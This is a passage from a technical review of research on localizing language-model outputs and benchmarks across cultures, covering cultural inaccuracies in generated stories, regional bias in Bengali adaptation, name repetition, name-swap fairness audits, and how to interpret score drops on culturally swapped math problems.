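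The filter coffee and the *rangoli* come from stories that *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) showed to people from the places described. One reader objected that many South Indians prefer tea. Another, from Amritsar, was given a story with a meal of *rajma chawal* with *sarson ka saag* and roti. Each dish is typical of the area, but people don't usually eat them together, and checking each entity separately would not reveal that fault.

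In the main study, 108 annotators from 71 places in India checked 540 stories by six models for faults and found at least one in 88% of them. That figure includes spelling mistakes and logical errors, so it overstates the cultural problem. English stories averaged 0.8 cultural inaccuracies. The annotators faulted 4.5% of the cultural items in Gemini 2.5 Pro's stories and 8.3% of those in GPT-4.1's. Stories set in small towns had about one more fault each than stories set in big cities.

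Bhagat and colleagues also turned the annotators' corrections into quiz questions. The models often gave correct answers about facts that their stories got wrong, scoring 76.9% in English and 59.8% in Indian languages. After a model adapts a text, a team could therefore ask it about each substitute separately. This check would still miss many faults, especially in languages other than English.

There is less evidence about how often stereotypes are offensive. Bhatt and colleagues compared the distinctive words in their stories with a published list of national stereotypes. They found matches for 61 countries, and for 19 of these, mostly in Africa and West Asia, the matching words were offensive on average. But even for Australia, which had the highest rate, fewer than 2% of the distinctive words were on the list. Some of the worst country scores may also depend on a single word. Many are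 exact thirds, such as 3.667 for Syria and Tunisia, which is what averaging three people's ratings of one word would give.

### The wrong Bengal

Bengali is a good test of whether models get the region right, because its speakers live mainly in Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. Suchdev and Lovato asked models for Bengali problems for pupils in India. They report that the Bengali versions used Bangladeshi taka in 77 of 101 currency mentions, whereas the Hindi versions always used rupees. One model also replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", the national anthem of Bangladesh.

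The currency figure probably overstates the problem. *Taka* is also the everyday Bengali word for the Indian rupee, and it appears in the Bengali text on Indian banknotes. A pupil in Kolkata would find a price of 100 taka normal. Only the sign ৳ or an explicit reference to Bangladesh would set a question in the wrong country, and the count doesn't separate these cases from the plain word. The researchers consulted colleagues about ambiguous cases, but "taka" in a back-translation may not have looked ambiguous to someone who doesn't know Bengali. The anthem is better evidence, although Rabindranath Tagore wrote the song long before Bangladesh existed and people in West Bengal know it too.

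Kabir and colleagues found the opposite preference with XCR-Bench. They took American and British culture-specific items from two databases of cultural facts and had language models write a sentence around each one. Two native speakers per target culture then adapted the sentences for China, the Arab world, West Bengal and Bangladesh, and an expert settled their disagreements. The paper gives two different totals for the parallel sentences, 4,136 and 4,900.

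The benchmark has three tasks: finding the culture-specific item in a sentence, guessing a blanked-out item, and adapting a marked item to another culture. Eight models were tested on them, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

Finding the items matters most for substitution, because a model can't replace an item it hasn't found. Scores on this task ranged from 49% to 60%. Averaged over the eight models, scores were 75% for stereotypes but only 43% for etiquette, such as not asking about someone's weight. Kabir and colleagues also name cultural references, such as the Fahrenheit scale, as a weakness. But at 56%, these were about as hard to find as cultural values, so etiquette is a much clearer weakness.

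They also conclude that models adapt less well to Bengali culture than to Chinese or Arab culture. When the models wrote in the target language, similarity to the human adaptations averaged 72% for Chinese, 66% for Arabic and about 44% for Bengali. But each language had a different scoring model, so these averages aren't directly comparable. When the models wrote in English, one scoring model scored all the adaptations, and the averages were 35% for Chinese culture, 30% for Arab culture, 31% for West Bengal and 29% for Bangladesh. These scores show almost no gap between Arab and Bengali culture.

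Kabir and colleagues tested for regional bias by comparing the same Bengali outputs with both the West Bengal and the Bangladesh answers. Models tended to replace Christmas or Halloween with a Hindu *puja* rather than Eid, and preferred *dada* to *bhai* for "brother". Both choices fit West Bengal better, although about 59% of Bengali speakers live in Bangladesh and roughly 71% are Muslim.

The measured bias is small. Four of the eight models were significantly closer to the West Bengal answers in at least one setting, by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The significance test checked only for bias toward West Bengal, but no model leaned the other way by more than 0.004. The prompt also specified "Bengali" culture without naming a country, so a *puja* was a legitimate answer. The result shows which region models tend to assume, but doesn't show whether they would ignore an instruction to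 use a particular one.

Models make similar assumptions within India. *Common to Whom?* (2026) tested them on multiple-choice questions about customs in five Indian regions, without saying which region was meant. A model with no regional preference would have chosen each region's answer about 20% of the time. The models chose Central India's 25% to 29% of the time and North India's 22% to 26%, while most chose West and East India's less than 19% of the time. The paper's explanations include the amount of Hindi text on the web and the influence of Bollywood. Naming the state or city in the prompt is therefore sensible, but it may not be enough, since the *rangoli* appeared in a story explicitly set in Kolkata.

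### Prompts and tools that reduce the faults

Repetition is the easiest fault to reduce, and the best evidence of it comes from fiction. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Two characters picked at random from one model's ordinary output had the same name 7.3% of the time on average, as if the model chose evenly among only about 14 names. In the French stories, 16.6% of the characters were called Leo, a name given to 0.7% of French newborns.

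They compared several remedies:

- **Asking for less clichéd names** didn't help. Repetition rose slightly in 13 of the 20 models, and the overall change was small enough to be chance.
- **Banning each model's 20 most common names** cut the chance of a match to about 1.6%, but the models then repeated new names and invented many of them. The share of English names that appear in official records fell from 52% to 20%.
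- **Letting the model reason first** made no improvement in any of the four model families they tested.
- **Drafting several sets of names and keeping count** worked best. The model writes the story with blanks and proposes five sets of names. A program then rejects any set with a name that is already too common in that model's output. Matches fell to 0.4%, and the share of real English names was 44%.

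The last method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. Most of the benefit comes from drafting alternatives, which reduced repetition by 89% without the count and by 95% with it.

A team with templates can draw names at random from a civil register, in proportion to how many people have each one. This gives realistic variety with much less effort than generating the names with a model. The team can then use the model only for entities that depend on the sentence, such as foods.

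These stories also show that newer models can still be repetitive. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had one of the highest rates of repetition, with a match in 18.8% of pairs, while GPT-5.4 Nano had 3.8%. Both are small models, so larger ones may behave differently.

For foods, a team can look up real examples from the target culture and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval. Hu, Morales-Garzón and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Culinary Crossroads* on recipes adapted between Spanish-speaking countries. They generated several versions of each recipe, measured how much the versions differed in meaning, and used a classifier to estimate how well they fitted the target cuisine.

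Ordinary retrieval reduced both variety and cultural fit. With a small Llama model, variety fell from 0.232 to 0.155 and cultural fit from 0.451 to 0.383. The model kept relying on the same few retrieved recipes, even when the selection was varied. Hu and colleagues then gave it a different group of recipes each time, along with its earlier answers and an instruction not to repeat them. Variety rose to 0.269 and cultural fit to 0.463, both slightly higher than without retrieval.

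The gain in cultural fit is small and was measured by an automatic classifier, so local cooks might not notice it. Showing the model its earlier choices would be easy with word problems, because a program can add a list of previously used foods to each new prompt. The retrieved examples need checking, because a recipe collection that comes mostly from Delhi will lead the model to put Delhi's food into problems meant for Chennai.

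## Using swapped names and entities to test fairness

Anyone who localizes a benchmark hopes that the new names won't affect the answers, and a fairness test swaps names to check whether they do. The method comes from research on hiring. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, randomly assigning each a White-sounding or African American-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more interview offers. Testers now give language models texts in which the names vary in the same way.

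### The counterfactual pair as an experiment

Let x be a text with a blank for a name, and let a and b be names from groups A and B. The function f turns the model's output into a number, for example 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse". The gap between the groups is

D = average over x, a and b of [f(x, a) − f(x, b)]

If a model approves 70% of applications under names from group A and 60% of the same applications under names from group B, the difference in approval rates, D, is 0.10. Testers interpret D as unequal treatment if it is further from zero than chance would explain.

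This interpretation depends on three assumptions: the model associates the names with the intended groups, the names convey nothing else that affects the output, and the right output is the same for both groups.

In 2017, Kusner and colleagues defined a more demanding standard called counterfactual fairness. A decision meets it if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, even though that would also have changed other things about them, such as their schooling. A name swap leaves the schooling unchanged, so it can detect a model that reacts to the name but not one that penalizes applicants for the school they went to.

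### How many people recognize the signal

Not everyone links a name to the group the tester has in mind. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 people in the United States which race or ethnicity they associated with first names. When a name meant to signal a Black person appeared without a surname, 75% of answers were "Black".

Recognition depended heavily on the mothers' education. Respondents identified 91.8% of the names typically chosen by the least educated Black mothers, such as DaShawn and Tanisha, but only 59.5% of those typically chosen by the most educated, such as Jalen and Nia.

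This can distort an audit. Suppose employers call back applicants they believe to be Black 10 percentage points less often than everyone else. At these recognition rates, the measured gap would be about 9 points for names like DaShawn and 6 points for names like Nia. A tester might conclude that a middle-class name protects applicants from discrimination, when some employers had not recognized the name as Black.

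Surnames also affect which group people associate with a name. Respondents recognized 92.4% of White first names as White when the surname was also typically White, but 17.8% when it was Hispanic. A program that fills {first name} and {last name} from separate lists can therefore produce many names whose group is unclear.

Models may pick up the signal even less often. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models to guess a user's race from a prompt. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" 99.3% of the time. When the prompt gave only a typically Black first name, it did so between 8.6% and 35.6% of the time. The model could also answer "unknown", so some of these names may have influenced it without leading to a guess. Still, even if people recognize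 what the names on a list signal, the list needs a separate check on the model being tested.

### What else a name signals

Names also convey social class. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected ratings of 1,000 full names from 11,530 people in the United States. On average, respondents thought people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with White or Asian names.

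Stating the person's education only partly reduced this effect. Respondents who were told that two people both had a degree from a public university still placed the one with the Black name in a lower social class. The difference was much smaller, but still present, when the degree was from an Ivy League university.

Bertrand and Mullainathan, by contrast, found little evidence that employers inferred class from the names on their résumés. Both findings could be correct, because Crabtree and colleagues asked people directly what a name suggested, while an employer skimming résumés may never think about it.

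Paired names can also suggest different ages, because names go in and out of fashion. Applicants named Leroy and Hunter differ in likely age as well as race. First names can also suggest how long a family has lived in a country. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, note that researchers have used immigrant parents' choice of names to study their attitudes to assimilation.

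*Name of Thrones* (2025), an audit of how language models rank students' names, found that the models gave higher status rankings to East and Southeast Asian students with Western first names, especially girls. Comparing Emily Chen with Emily Miller is therefore a different test from comparing Xiaoming Chen with Emily Miller.

Names also differ in ways that aren't social, such as how common they are and how many tokens they take up. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) found that the number of tokens in a name affected a model's answers even among names associated with the same race and gender.

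### The case against names as stand-ins

Gautam and colleagues object more generally to using names to represent gender or race. They argue that nobody can know how often a name indicates the wrong gender or race without asking the people who have that name, and that the answers from one setting don't apply to another.

Lockhart and colleagues compared the output of name-based tools with what nearly 20,000 social science authors reported about themselves. Overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86%, depending on the tool. The tools assigned the wrong race or ethnicity to fewer than 10% of White, Chinese and Korean authors, but to 55% to 75% of Filipino, Black, and Middle Eastern and North African authors.

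Gender-ambiguous names cause problems whether a tool assigns them a gender or excludes them. If 60% of people called Miaoran were women, a tool that labeled them all female would be wrong about the other 40%, and a tool that excluded the name would drop everyone called Miaoran from the data.

What a name indicates about a person also depends on the country and the script. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany, and many Chinese names lose their link with gender when written in Latin letters. South Indian names often indicate caste, which an audit built on American racial categories would miss.

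The ethical objections follow largely from these errors. Guessing gender from names misgenders many trans people and usually leaves out non-binary people. Guessing ethnicity or religion can help a government find members of a persecuted group. Gautam and colleagues also object that such methods reinforce the belief that a name reveals who somebody is.

They still accept studies of the associations that models have with names, but not conclusions about real people based only on their names. They consider it "marginally acceptable" to study bias with imaginary people whose names stand for a group, as most name-swap tests do.

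Much of the evidence about errors matters less for a swap test, because an invented applicant has no identity for the tester to get wrong. Coverage is still a problem, because a test with one list of men's names and one of women's names can't show how a model treats non-binary people, and a list of distinctive names represents only part of a group. In New York, only 18.9% of Black children born between 1994 and 2012 had a name that Black mothers chose more often than White mothers did, according to Gaddis.

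### When the perceived signal is enough

Defenders of hiring audits reasonably reply to part of this critique that an employer reading a résumé doesn't know the applicant's identity either, and reacts to whatever the name suggests. If DaShawn's name makes an employer think of poverty as well as race, and the employer rejects him for that reason, he has still lost the interview because of his name. Crabtree and colleagues say this view treats the link with class as "a feature, not a bug".

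The reply works for questions about how people with particular names are treated, but not for questions about causes or about everyone in a group.

| Question | Is the perceived signal enough? | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| Does a résumé get fewer interviews with the name DaShawn than with the name Jake? | Yes | Swap only the name |
| Does the gap come from race or from class? | No, because the name signals both | Combine each name with different levels of education or income |
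| How does a model treat Black applicants in general? | No, because most don't have distinctive names | Add other ways of signalling race, and report each one separately |
| How many of a company's employees are Black? | No, because this is a question about real identities | Ask the employees |

In the design that combines names with education, the effects of race and class are hard to separate. Suppose the gap between Jake and DaShawn is 10 points when the résumé doesn't mention education, and 4 points when both have the same elite degree. The degree reduces the gap by 6 points, but this doesn't show that class accounts for 6 points and race for only 4. Employers may have assumed DaShawn was poor because they took him to be Black, in which case the 6 points are also partly an effect of race.

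### When the output should stay the same

In some tasks the output should never depend on the name. Suppose Jake Walsh and DaShawn Washington each apply for a $10,000 loan, with the same income, debts and repayment history. Their applications contain everything the lender may legitimately consider, so a model should make the same decision for both. If the model approves applications with Jake's name more often across many such pairs, the gap is evidence of unfair treatment. It would be unfair even if names predicted repayment, and US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race.

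The tester has to make sure the file is complete. If the income is missing, the model may infer one from the name. That is also unfair to DaShawn, but the remedy is different. Running the pair again with the income included would show whether the missing information caused the gap.

In other tasks, giving everyone the same output would be a mistake. Suppose one host asks whether to serve a lasagne of halal beef and cheese to Muslim guests who keep halal, and another asks the same about Jewish guests who keep kosher. The dish suits the first group, but kosher rules forbid eating meat with dairy. A model that approved the lasagne in both cases would pass an invariance test but give the second host bad advice.

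For a question like this, the tester needs a separate answer key for each group, and should compare how often the model is right:

D = accuracy for group A − accuracy for group B

The model then has to serve both groups equally well, though not necessarily with the same answer. Even a name swap can change the right answer if the name refers to a known person. An and Rudinger give the example of a question about a birth year, where the answer is 1723 for Adam Smith and 1894 for Bessie Smith.

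The harder case is a user who gives a name but doesn't mention a diet. If Yusuf asks for a dinner recipe, his name is some evidence that he avoids pork, but many people named Yusuf don't. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested names from several cultures and found that models adapt their answers to the culture a name suggests. They warn that this can assign people to the wrong culture and overlook differences between people who share one.

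A model can get a user's name from, for example, a CV or a chatbot's stored memory, without the user intending it as information about culture. It therefore seems sensible to expect the same recipes for Yusuf and Jake unless one of them mentions a diet, and the model's reply can include a question about that.

### One group signalled in four ways

The audit by Tonneau and colleagues is the most thorough recent test of whether names give the same result as other signals. It used 14.8 million prompts in which users ask for advice on health, salaries or the law. In one, the user asks whether to see a doctor about two days of unexplained weight loss. The researchers chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on race or gender, and required each reply to be yes, no or a number.

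The prompts signalled race by giving the user's first name, stating the user's race, including an earlier conversation by someone of that race, or phrasing the question in African American English. The study ran these prompts on GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

On average, answers showed almost no difference between users with Black names and users with White names. Including a name changed the answers compared with a prompt that gave no name, but Black and White names changed them in nearly the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99 between the two sets of changes.

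Other signals often led to different conclusions. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model examined, the model favoured Black users under at least one signal and White users under another, and the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. An audit with only one signal would contradict the direction most signals agreed on in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, so these figures measure disagreement more than error.

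Dialect gave the most distinctive results but is the hardest signal to interpret. The researchers compared each question in standard English with a version rewritten in African American English, so the wording changed along with the user's implied race. OLMo 2 never predicted from the dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers differed more between the two versions than any other model's did. The wording itself may have caused the difference.

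The salary results suggest why comparing names can miss a gap. When GPT-5.2 guessed that a user was Black, it recommended a salary about $1,239 higher than when it guessed White, after adjustment for the prompt, the intended race and the reading level. If it guessed Black for only a fifth of users with Black names and treated the rest like White users, the average gap between Black and White names would be about $250, which is easy to miss among software engineers' salaries. This calculation is rough because the model's stated guess may not have caused the higher recommendation.

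Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, which tested six signals across seven models and four writing and advice tasks. The signals mostly had similar effects, but they differed enough to change findings about bias. An audit that finds no gap between names is therefore good evidence about names in that setting, but weak evidence that the model treats the groups equally.

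### Arab and Western entities in Arabic sentences

The same kind of test can use foods, drinks and places as well as names. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) presents CAMeL, which contains 20,368 Arab and Western entities of eight types, including clothing, authors and sports clubs. It also contains 628 sentences from Arabic Twitter posts, each with a blank in place of the original entity. In 250 of them, the context calls for an Arab entity, as in a sentence about praying and hearing a recitation of the Quran in a certain place. The other 378 are neutral.

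The researchers used this material for several tests on 16 models. In one, they asked for stories about characters with Arab or Western names and compared the adjectives. Words such as "poor" were more common in stories about Arab characters, and words such as "wealthy" in stories about Western ones. Stories about Arab characters often began with the character being born into a poor and modest family.

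Two other tests assume that the right answer stays the same when the entity changes. The researchers made 100 versions of each sentence that calls for an Arab entity, 50 with Arab entities and 50 with Western ones. When models had to find the names of people and places, most did better on the Western ones. The difference was about 5 points out of 100 for people's names and up to 20 for places. When models had to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, nearly all mistook positive sentences for negative ones more often if the entity was Arab.

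Incoherent swaps affect these two results differently. The contexts were chosen to suit Arab entities, so a Western entity often makes the sentence odd. The models still found Western names more easily, which makes the gap stronger evidence of a real weakness with Arab names. The sentiment result is harder to interpret, because the oddness itself can make a sentence seem more or less positive.

The last test asks which entity a model considers more likely in the blank. For one sentence, the Cultural Bias Score is

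CBS = pairs in which the Western entity is more likely / all pairs of an Arab and a Western entity

The score is the percentage of Arab-Western entity pairs in which the model assigns the Western entity a higher probability. For example, 50 Arab and 50 Western entities make 2,500 pairs, and if the Western entity is more likely in 1,000 of them, the score is 40%. In a sentence that calls for an Arab entity, a good model should score close to 0%. The models averaged between about 40% and 65%, roughly the same as on neutral sentences.

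Naous and colleagues interpret this as a preference for Western entities. But a model that ignored the context and chose at random would score 50%, so most of these scores are clearer evidence of a failure to use the context than of a preference. Putting a few Arab examples before the sentence lowered the score for most models, while adding only a label for Arab culture had little effect.

The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, with GPT-4 among the strongest. Later models may do better, particularly at using the context, so these scores may not describe current models.

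### Separating bias from poor performance

A model can also get a fairness question wrong because it can't do the task. *MBBQ* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024) has 98 BBQ templates about shared stereotypes, in English, Dutch, Spanish and Turkish. To address this problem, it includes a control set with the same questions, but with first names in place of the descriptions that identify a group. In the item about booking an Uber, for example, the grandfather and grandson might become Noah and Liam.

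The names here are meant to signal no difference between the two people, whereas an audit uses names to signal one. Both names in a question are of the same gender and come from a list of the 30 most popular baby names in that language in 2022. A model that gives wrong answers about Noah and Liam has trouble with the task. If it answers those questions correctly but says the grandfather had trouble with the phone when the text doesn't say who did, a stereotype is the more likely explanation.

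A low bias score can be misleading, because a model that guesses at random picks stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers equally often and so scores about zero. Falcon 7B answered only 16.2% of the control questions correctly, where guessing would give 33%, and in Turkish it almost never produced a usable answer. Neplenbroek and colleagues excluded it from the bias analysis, along with another model that was barely better than chance. For each remaining model, they used only the templates on which that model beat chance in all four languages when the text contained the answer.

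MBBQ measures bias on questions with no answer in the text in the same way as KoBBQ. For questions whose text does contain the answer, the formula is

bias = (correct answers where the stereotype holds − correct answers where it doesn't) / all such questions

Suppose there are 100 of these questions, and the correct answer fits the stereotype in half of them. A model that gets 45 right in that half and 35 right in the other has a bias score of 0.10, meaning it is right more often when the correct answer fits the stereotype.

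Accuracy still affects the scores after this filtering. On questions with no answer in the text, a model can show bias only when it gets the question wrong, so the bias score can't be larger than the share of wrong answers. The results for Zephyr 7B, a small open model, show how this can distort a comparison between languages. The last column shows the bias score divided by the share of wrong answers.

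| Language | Accuracy | Bias score | Bias per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.1% | 0.085 | 0.17 |
| Dutch | 24.9% | 0.123 | 0.16 |
| Spanish | 41.5% | 0.130 | 0.22 |
| Turkish | 39.9% | 0.040 | 0.07 |

Zephyr's bias score is considerably higher in Dutch than in English. But it also made many more mistakes in Dutch, and those mistakes leaned towards the stereotype about as strongly as its English ones. Spanish has both the highest bias score and the mistakes that lean most strongly towards the stereotype, so its higher score is harder to explain by accuracy alone. Dutch users still receive more stereotyped answers than English users. To fix this, developers should probably start with the model's tendency to guess when the text doesn't give the answer.

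## What a change in score after a swap shows

MBBQ's control questions show whether a model can do the task at all, but the studies that swap entities in math problems have no comparable control. If a model scores 95% on GSM8K and 93% on a Pakistani version, the drop could be due to the unfamiliar names and foods, errors introduced by the swap, or chance. Three studies report drops of this kind, and each presents them as a sign that models' mathematical ability depends on cultural setting. Many of the drops are too consistent to be chance, but none of the studies can establish what caused them.

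### The results of the three studies

| | Karim and colleagues | Tomar and colleagues | Azime and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the problems | English | English | African languages and French, plus an English version |
| Problems per version | 1,198 | 1,319 | About 250 |
| Models | 14 | 6, all open | 6 |
| Scoring | Right in all three attempts | Accuracy under each of five prompts | Final number only, with no working |
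| Reported change | Falls of 0.3 to 6.3 points | From a fall of 13 points to a gain of 1.3 | Falls of up to 9 points in translation, some gains in English |

Karim and colleagues have the most consistent results. All 14 models did worse on all six countries' versions. The average drop was 2.2 points, and country averages ranged only from 1.8 points for Haiti to 2.5 for Somalia. Their abstract gives the largest drop as 5.9 points, but their detailed results include a drop of 6.3 points, for Phi-3 Medium on the Solomon Islands version.

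The scoring rule, which counts a problem as solved only if the model gets it right on all three attempts, makes drops in score look larger than they would on a single attempt. A model with a 95% chance of solving any problem on each attempt gets all three right 85.7% of the time. At 94% this becomes 83.1%, so a one-point drop per attempt lowers the score by 2.7 points. The effect is smaller in practice, because models solve many problems every time and fail others every time.

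In the best-known result from Tomar and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 13 points on the African version across five prompts. Most of that drop came from one prompt, which gave a worked example and told the model to think step by step. With that prompt, the model's score fell from 77.0% to 33.2% on the African version but stayed between 72% and 75% on the other four regional versions. With the other four prompts, the model lost an average of 5 points on the African version. The paper doesn't explain the 33.2% score, which looks like the result of a technical fault, perhaps answers in a format that the grading program couldn't read.

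Answer format affected other scores too. Gemma-2-9B solved 9% of the original American problems when the prompt had no example, and 75% when it had one. The example added 3 balls and 2 balls, so it can't have taught the model much arithmetic, but it did show where to put the answer.

Tomar and colleagues describe Gemma-3-27B as resistant to cultural change because, on average, it gained 1.3 points on the Chinese version and slightly less on the African and Japanese ones. But it lost 10.8 points on the Indian version, again largely because of one prompt. Its gains come from the two step-by-step prompts, under which it did unusually badly on the American originals. The gains and the Indian loss are therefore weak evidence about culture.

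In the study's cleanest evidence, Qwen-2.5-72B scored about 94% on the originals under three of the prompts and lost only 1.7 to 4.0 points on the regional versions. The losses were similar across these prompts, so a formatting accident is unlikely to explain them. They are also close to what Karim and colleagues found.

Azime and colleagues told models to give only the final number because worked solutions are hard to grade in low-resource languages. This kept scores low, at around 30% or less in the translated languages. GPT-4o-mini lost up to 9 points when local names and currencies replaced the English ones. That was the largest change in about a hundred comparisons between the two versions of the benchmark in the same language, so the typical change was smaller.

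In the same study's English results, however, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B scored higher on problems with African names and currencies than on the ordinary problems. If names like Camari made the problems harder for these models, the English scores should have fallen as well. The difference may arise because people translated the original test set, while a language model edited the localized sentences. Awkward edits could lower the Swahili score without affecting the English one.

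In the loan problem that opens the paper, the model's answer is 106.12 in English and in plain translation, but 106 after the swap, when Camari owes Julani shillings. The answer is 106.12 if interest compounds monthly and 106 if it doesn't. The problem's wording allows either, but GSM8K's key has 106, so the swap corrected the answer according to the key. When a problem has two reasonable readings, any change to it can change the model's answer.

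All these models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The sizes of the score drops are therefore out of date, but interpreting such drops would pose the same problem in a new study.

### McNemar's test

A model attempts the original and swapped versions of the same problems, so the informative problems are those where its result changed. A problem is "lost" if the model solved only the original version, and "gained" if it solved only the swapped version. Karim and colleagues and Tomar and colleagues both use McNemar's test, which is based only on the lost and gained problems. If the swap makes no difference, a problem whose result changed is as likely to be gained as lost.

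Suppose a model loses 40 of 1,198 problems and gains 16. The net loss is 24 problems, or 2.0 points. Of the 56 problems that changed, about 28 should have gone each way. In the form that Tomar and colleagues give, the test statistic is

χ² = (|lost − gained| − 1)² / (lost + gained) = (24 − 1)² / 56 ≈ 9.4

This gives a p-value of about 0.002, meaning chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 500 tries. The fall is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

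The result depends heavily on how many answers change in both directions, as four real comparisons from Karim and colleagues show.

| Model and version | Lost | Gained | Net fall | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Solomon Islands | 33 | 9 | 2.0 points | 0.0003 |
| GPT-4o, Pakistan | 45 | 21 | 2.0 points | 0.004 |
| Phi-3 Medium, Moldova | 131 | 105 | 2.2 points | 0.10 |
| Mistral Saba, Pakistan | 48 | 45 | 0.3 points | 0.84 |

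Phi-3 Medium's score fell slightly more than Gemini's, but the drop isn't significant because the model's answers were so unstable. It would be wrong to call Phi-3 Medium the more robust model.

Of the study's 84 comparisons, 51 are significant at the 0.05 level. None of the six comparisons for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is significant, nor are any of those for Mistral Saba. Both models still did slightly worse on every version, so "no significant change" here means a small loss that the test couldn't distinguish from chance.

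Karim and colleagues suggest that Saba handled the Pakistani problems well because Mistral trained it on text from the Middle East and South Asia. The counts only weakly support this explanation. Saba had a net loss of three problems on the Pakistani version and four on the Haitian one, though nobody has suggested that it was trained on much text about Haiti.

### How 24 damaged items could explain everything

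McNemar's test shows that something about the swapped version lowered the score, but it doesn't identify the cause. Suppose that 24 of the 1,198 swapped problems are damaged, so that the answer key no longer fits, and that the model could solve all 24 in their original form. It will lose those 24. If, by chance, it also loses 16 of the sound problems and gains 16 others, the totals are again 40 lost and 16 gained, with the same p-value of 0.002, even though culture had no effect.

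Twenty-four items are 2% of the set, and finding no faults in a sample of 150 can't rule out a fault rate that low. The data from Karim and colleagues do contain some damaged items, such as the holiday for a brother-in-law.

Damage can also explain why the drops are so consistent. The six countries' versions share one set of templates, so a template with a missing possessive or a split decimal can cause errors in many models across all six. Each model's six drops are also measured from the same original score on the American test, so if that score was high by chance, all six drops are too large. The 84 comparisons are therefore much less independent than they look.

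Reviewers checking for faulty problems should read the lost and gained ones together, without knowing which are which. Removing only the faulty lost problems makes the net loss look too small. Suppose 8 of the 40 lost problems and 3 of the 16 gained ones contain faults. A team that reads only the lost ones will remove 8 and report a net loss of 16. If it read both groups by the same rule, it would remove 11 and report a net loss of 19.

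### Memorized originals

Models have very probably seen GSM8K in training, and Karim and colleagues give this as a reason to make new versions. But they still use the original problems as their baseline, and memorization inflates scores on those problems. A model that recalls some of the answers will do worse on any rewritten version, whether the new names come from Pakistan or from Ohio.

In one problem, Jim watches television and then reads three times a week, and Mixtral-8x7B correctly calculated a total of 36 hours over four weeks. When Tomar and colleagues changed Jim to Rohan, Musa, Li, Sujin or Ken, the model left out the three times a week in every case and answered 12. Nothing else in the problem had changed, so damage to the problem can't explain the errors.

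The model may reason better about Jim because he is American, but it would behave the same way if it had memorized the Jim problem. Changing Jim to Tom would help distinguish these explanations. This is a same-culture control swap, which replaces entities with others from the original culture. If Mixtral also gets 12 for Tom, its answer didn't change because the five other names were foreign. None of the three studies ran this control.

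Memorization can also hide a loss, because the swaps keep the numbers and a model may recognize an old problem despite the new names and recall its answer. In the holiday problem, a model that remembered the original would answer 15,400 and get full marks, even though the swapped text no longer clearly supports two tickets. On balance, memorization could either widen or narrow the gap.

### Chance differences between fillings

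In these studies, each country's version comes from filling the templates once. Another draw from the same list of Pakistani names would change the score somewhat, by an unknown amount.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, measured this variation for American-style problems. They filled each of 100 GSM8K templates 50 times, which gave 50 test sets of 100 problems, and ran 25 models on them. When both the names and the numbers varied, Gemma-2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher.

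They take this spread as a sign that the models' reasoning is fragile, but scores on sets of 100 problems vary a good deal by chance. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of 4 points. Among 50 such sets, the best and worst scores will typically differ by about 18 points. Scores on the real sets vary less, since each set contains the same 100 templates and some of those are always easy. Still, chance is enough to explain a range of 12 to 15 points.

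Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models' scores varied less when only the names changed (which here includes foods, places and currencies) than when the numbers changed. The models' scores on the original problems were also close to the middle of the range of their scores on the sets with new names. When the numbers changed too, the original score was usually above the middle, which they suggest may be due to memorization.

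This is the closest published result to a same-culture control swap, and it suggests that changing names alone lowers scores only slightly. But it doesn't show where a 2-point loss comes from. The original score is based on 100 problems, so 2 points are two problems. The experiment also used different prompts and mostly different models, so its result can't be subtracted from the Pakistani or Somali drops.

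### Rare, ambiguous and heavily split words

Substitutes are also spelled differently from the originals. Karim and colleagues mention the way names are split into tokens as a possible cause of the score drops they found, but other evidence is mixed.

An and Rudinger tried to separate the effect of a name's length in tokens from the effect of the race or gender it suggests. They put 686 first names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations and recorded, for each name, which words in the wrong options led the model to choose those options. They then used a simple rule to predict from this record alone which of two groups a name belonged to. If the model treated the groups alike, the predictions would be right about half the time. For the language model BERT, they were right nearly every time, both for groups that differed only in token length and for most groups that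 differed only in race or gender.

The effect of a name's frequency is harder to separate from that of its token length, because common names tend to be single tokens. White men's names are the most likely to be both common and a single token. The effects were weaker in the two other models tested, RoBERTa and GPT-2. All three models are old and small by current standards. The experiment measured differences in treatment, so it doesn't show that longer names lead to more mistakes.

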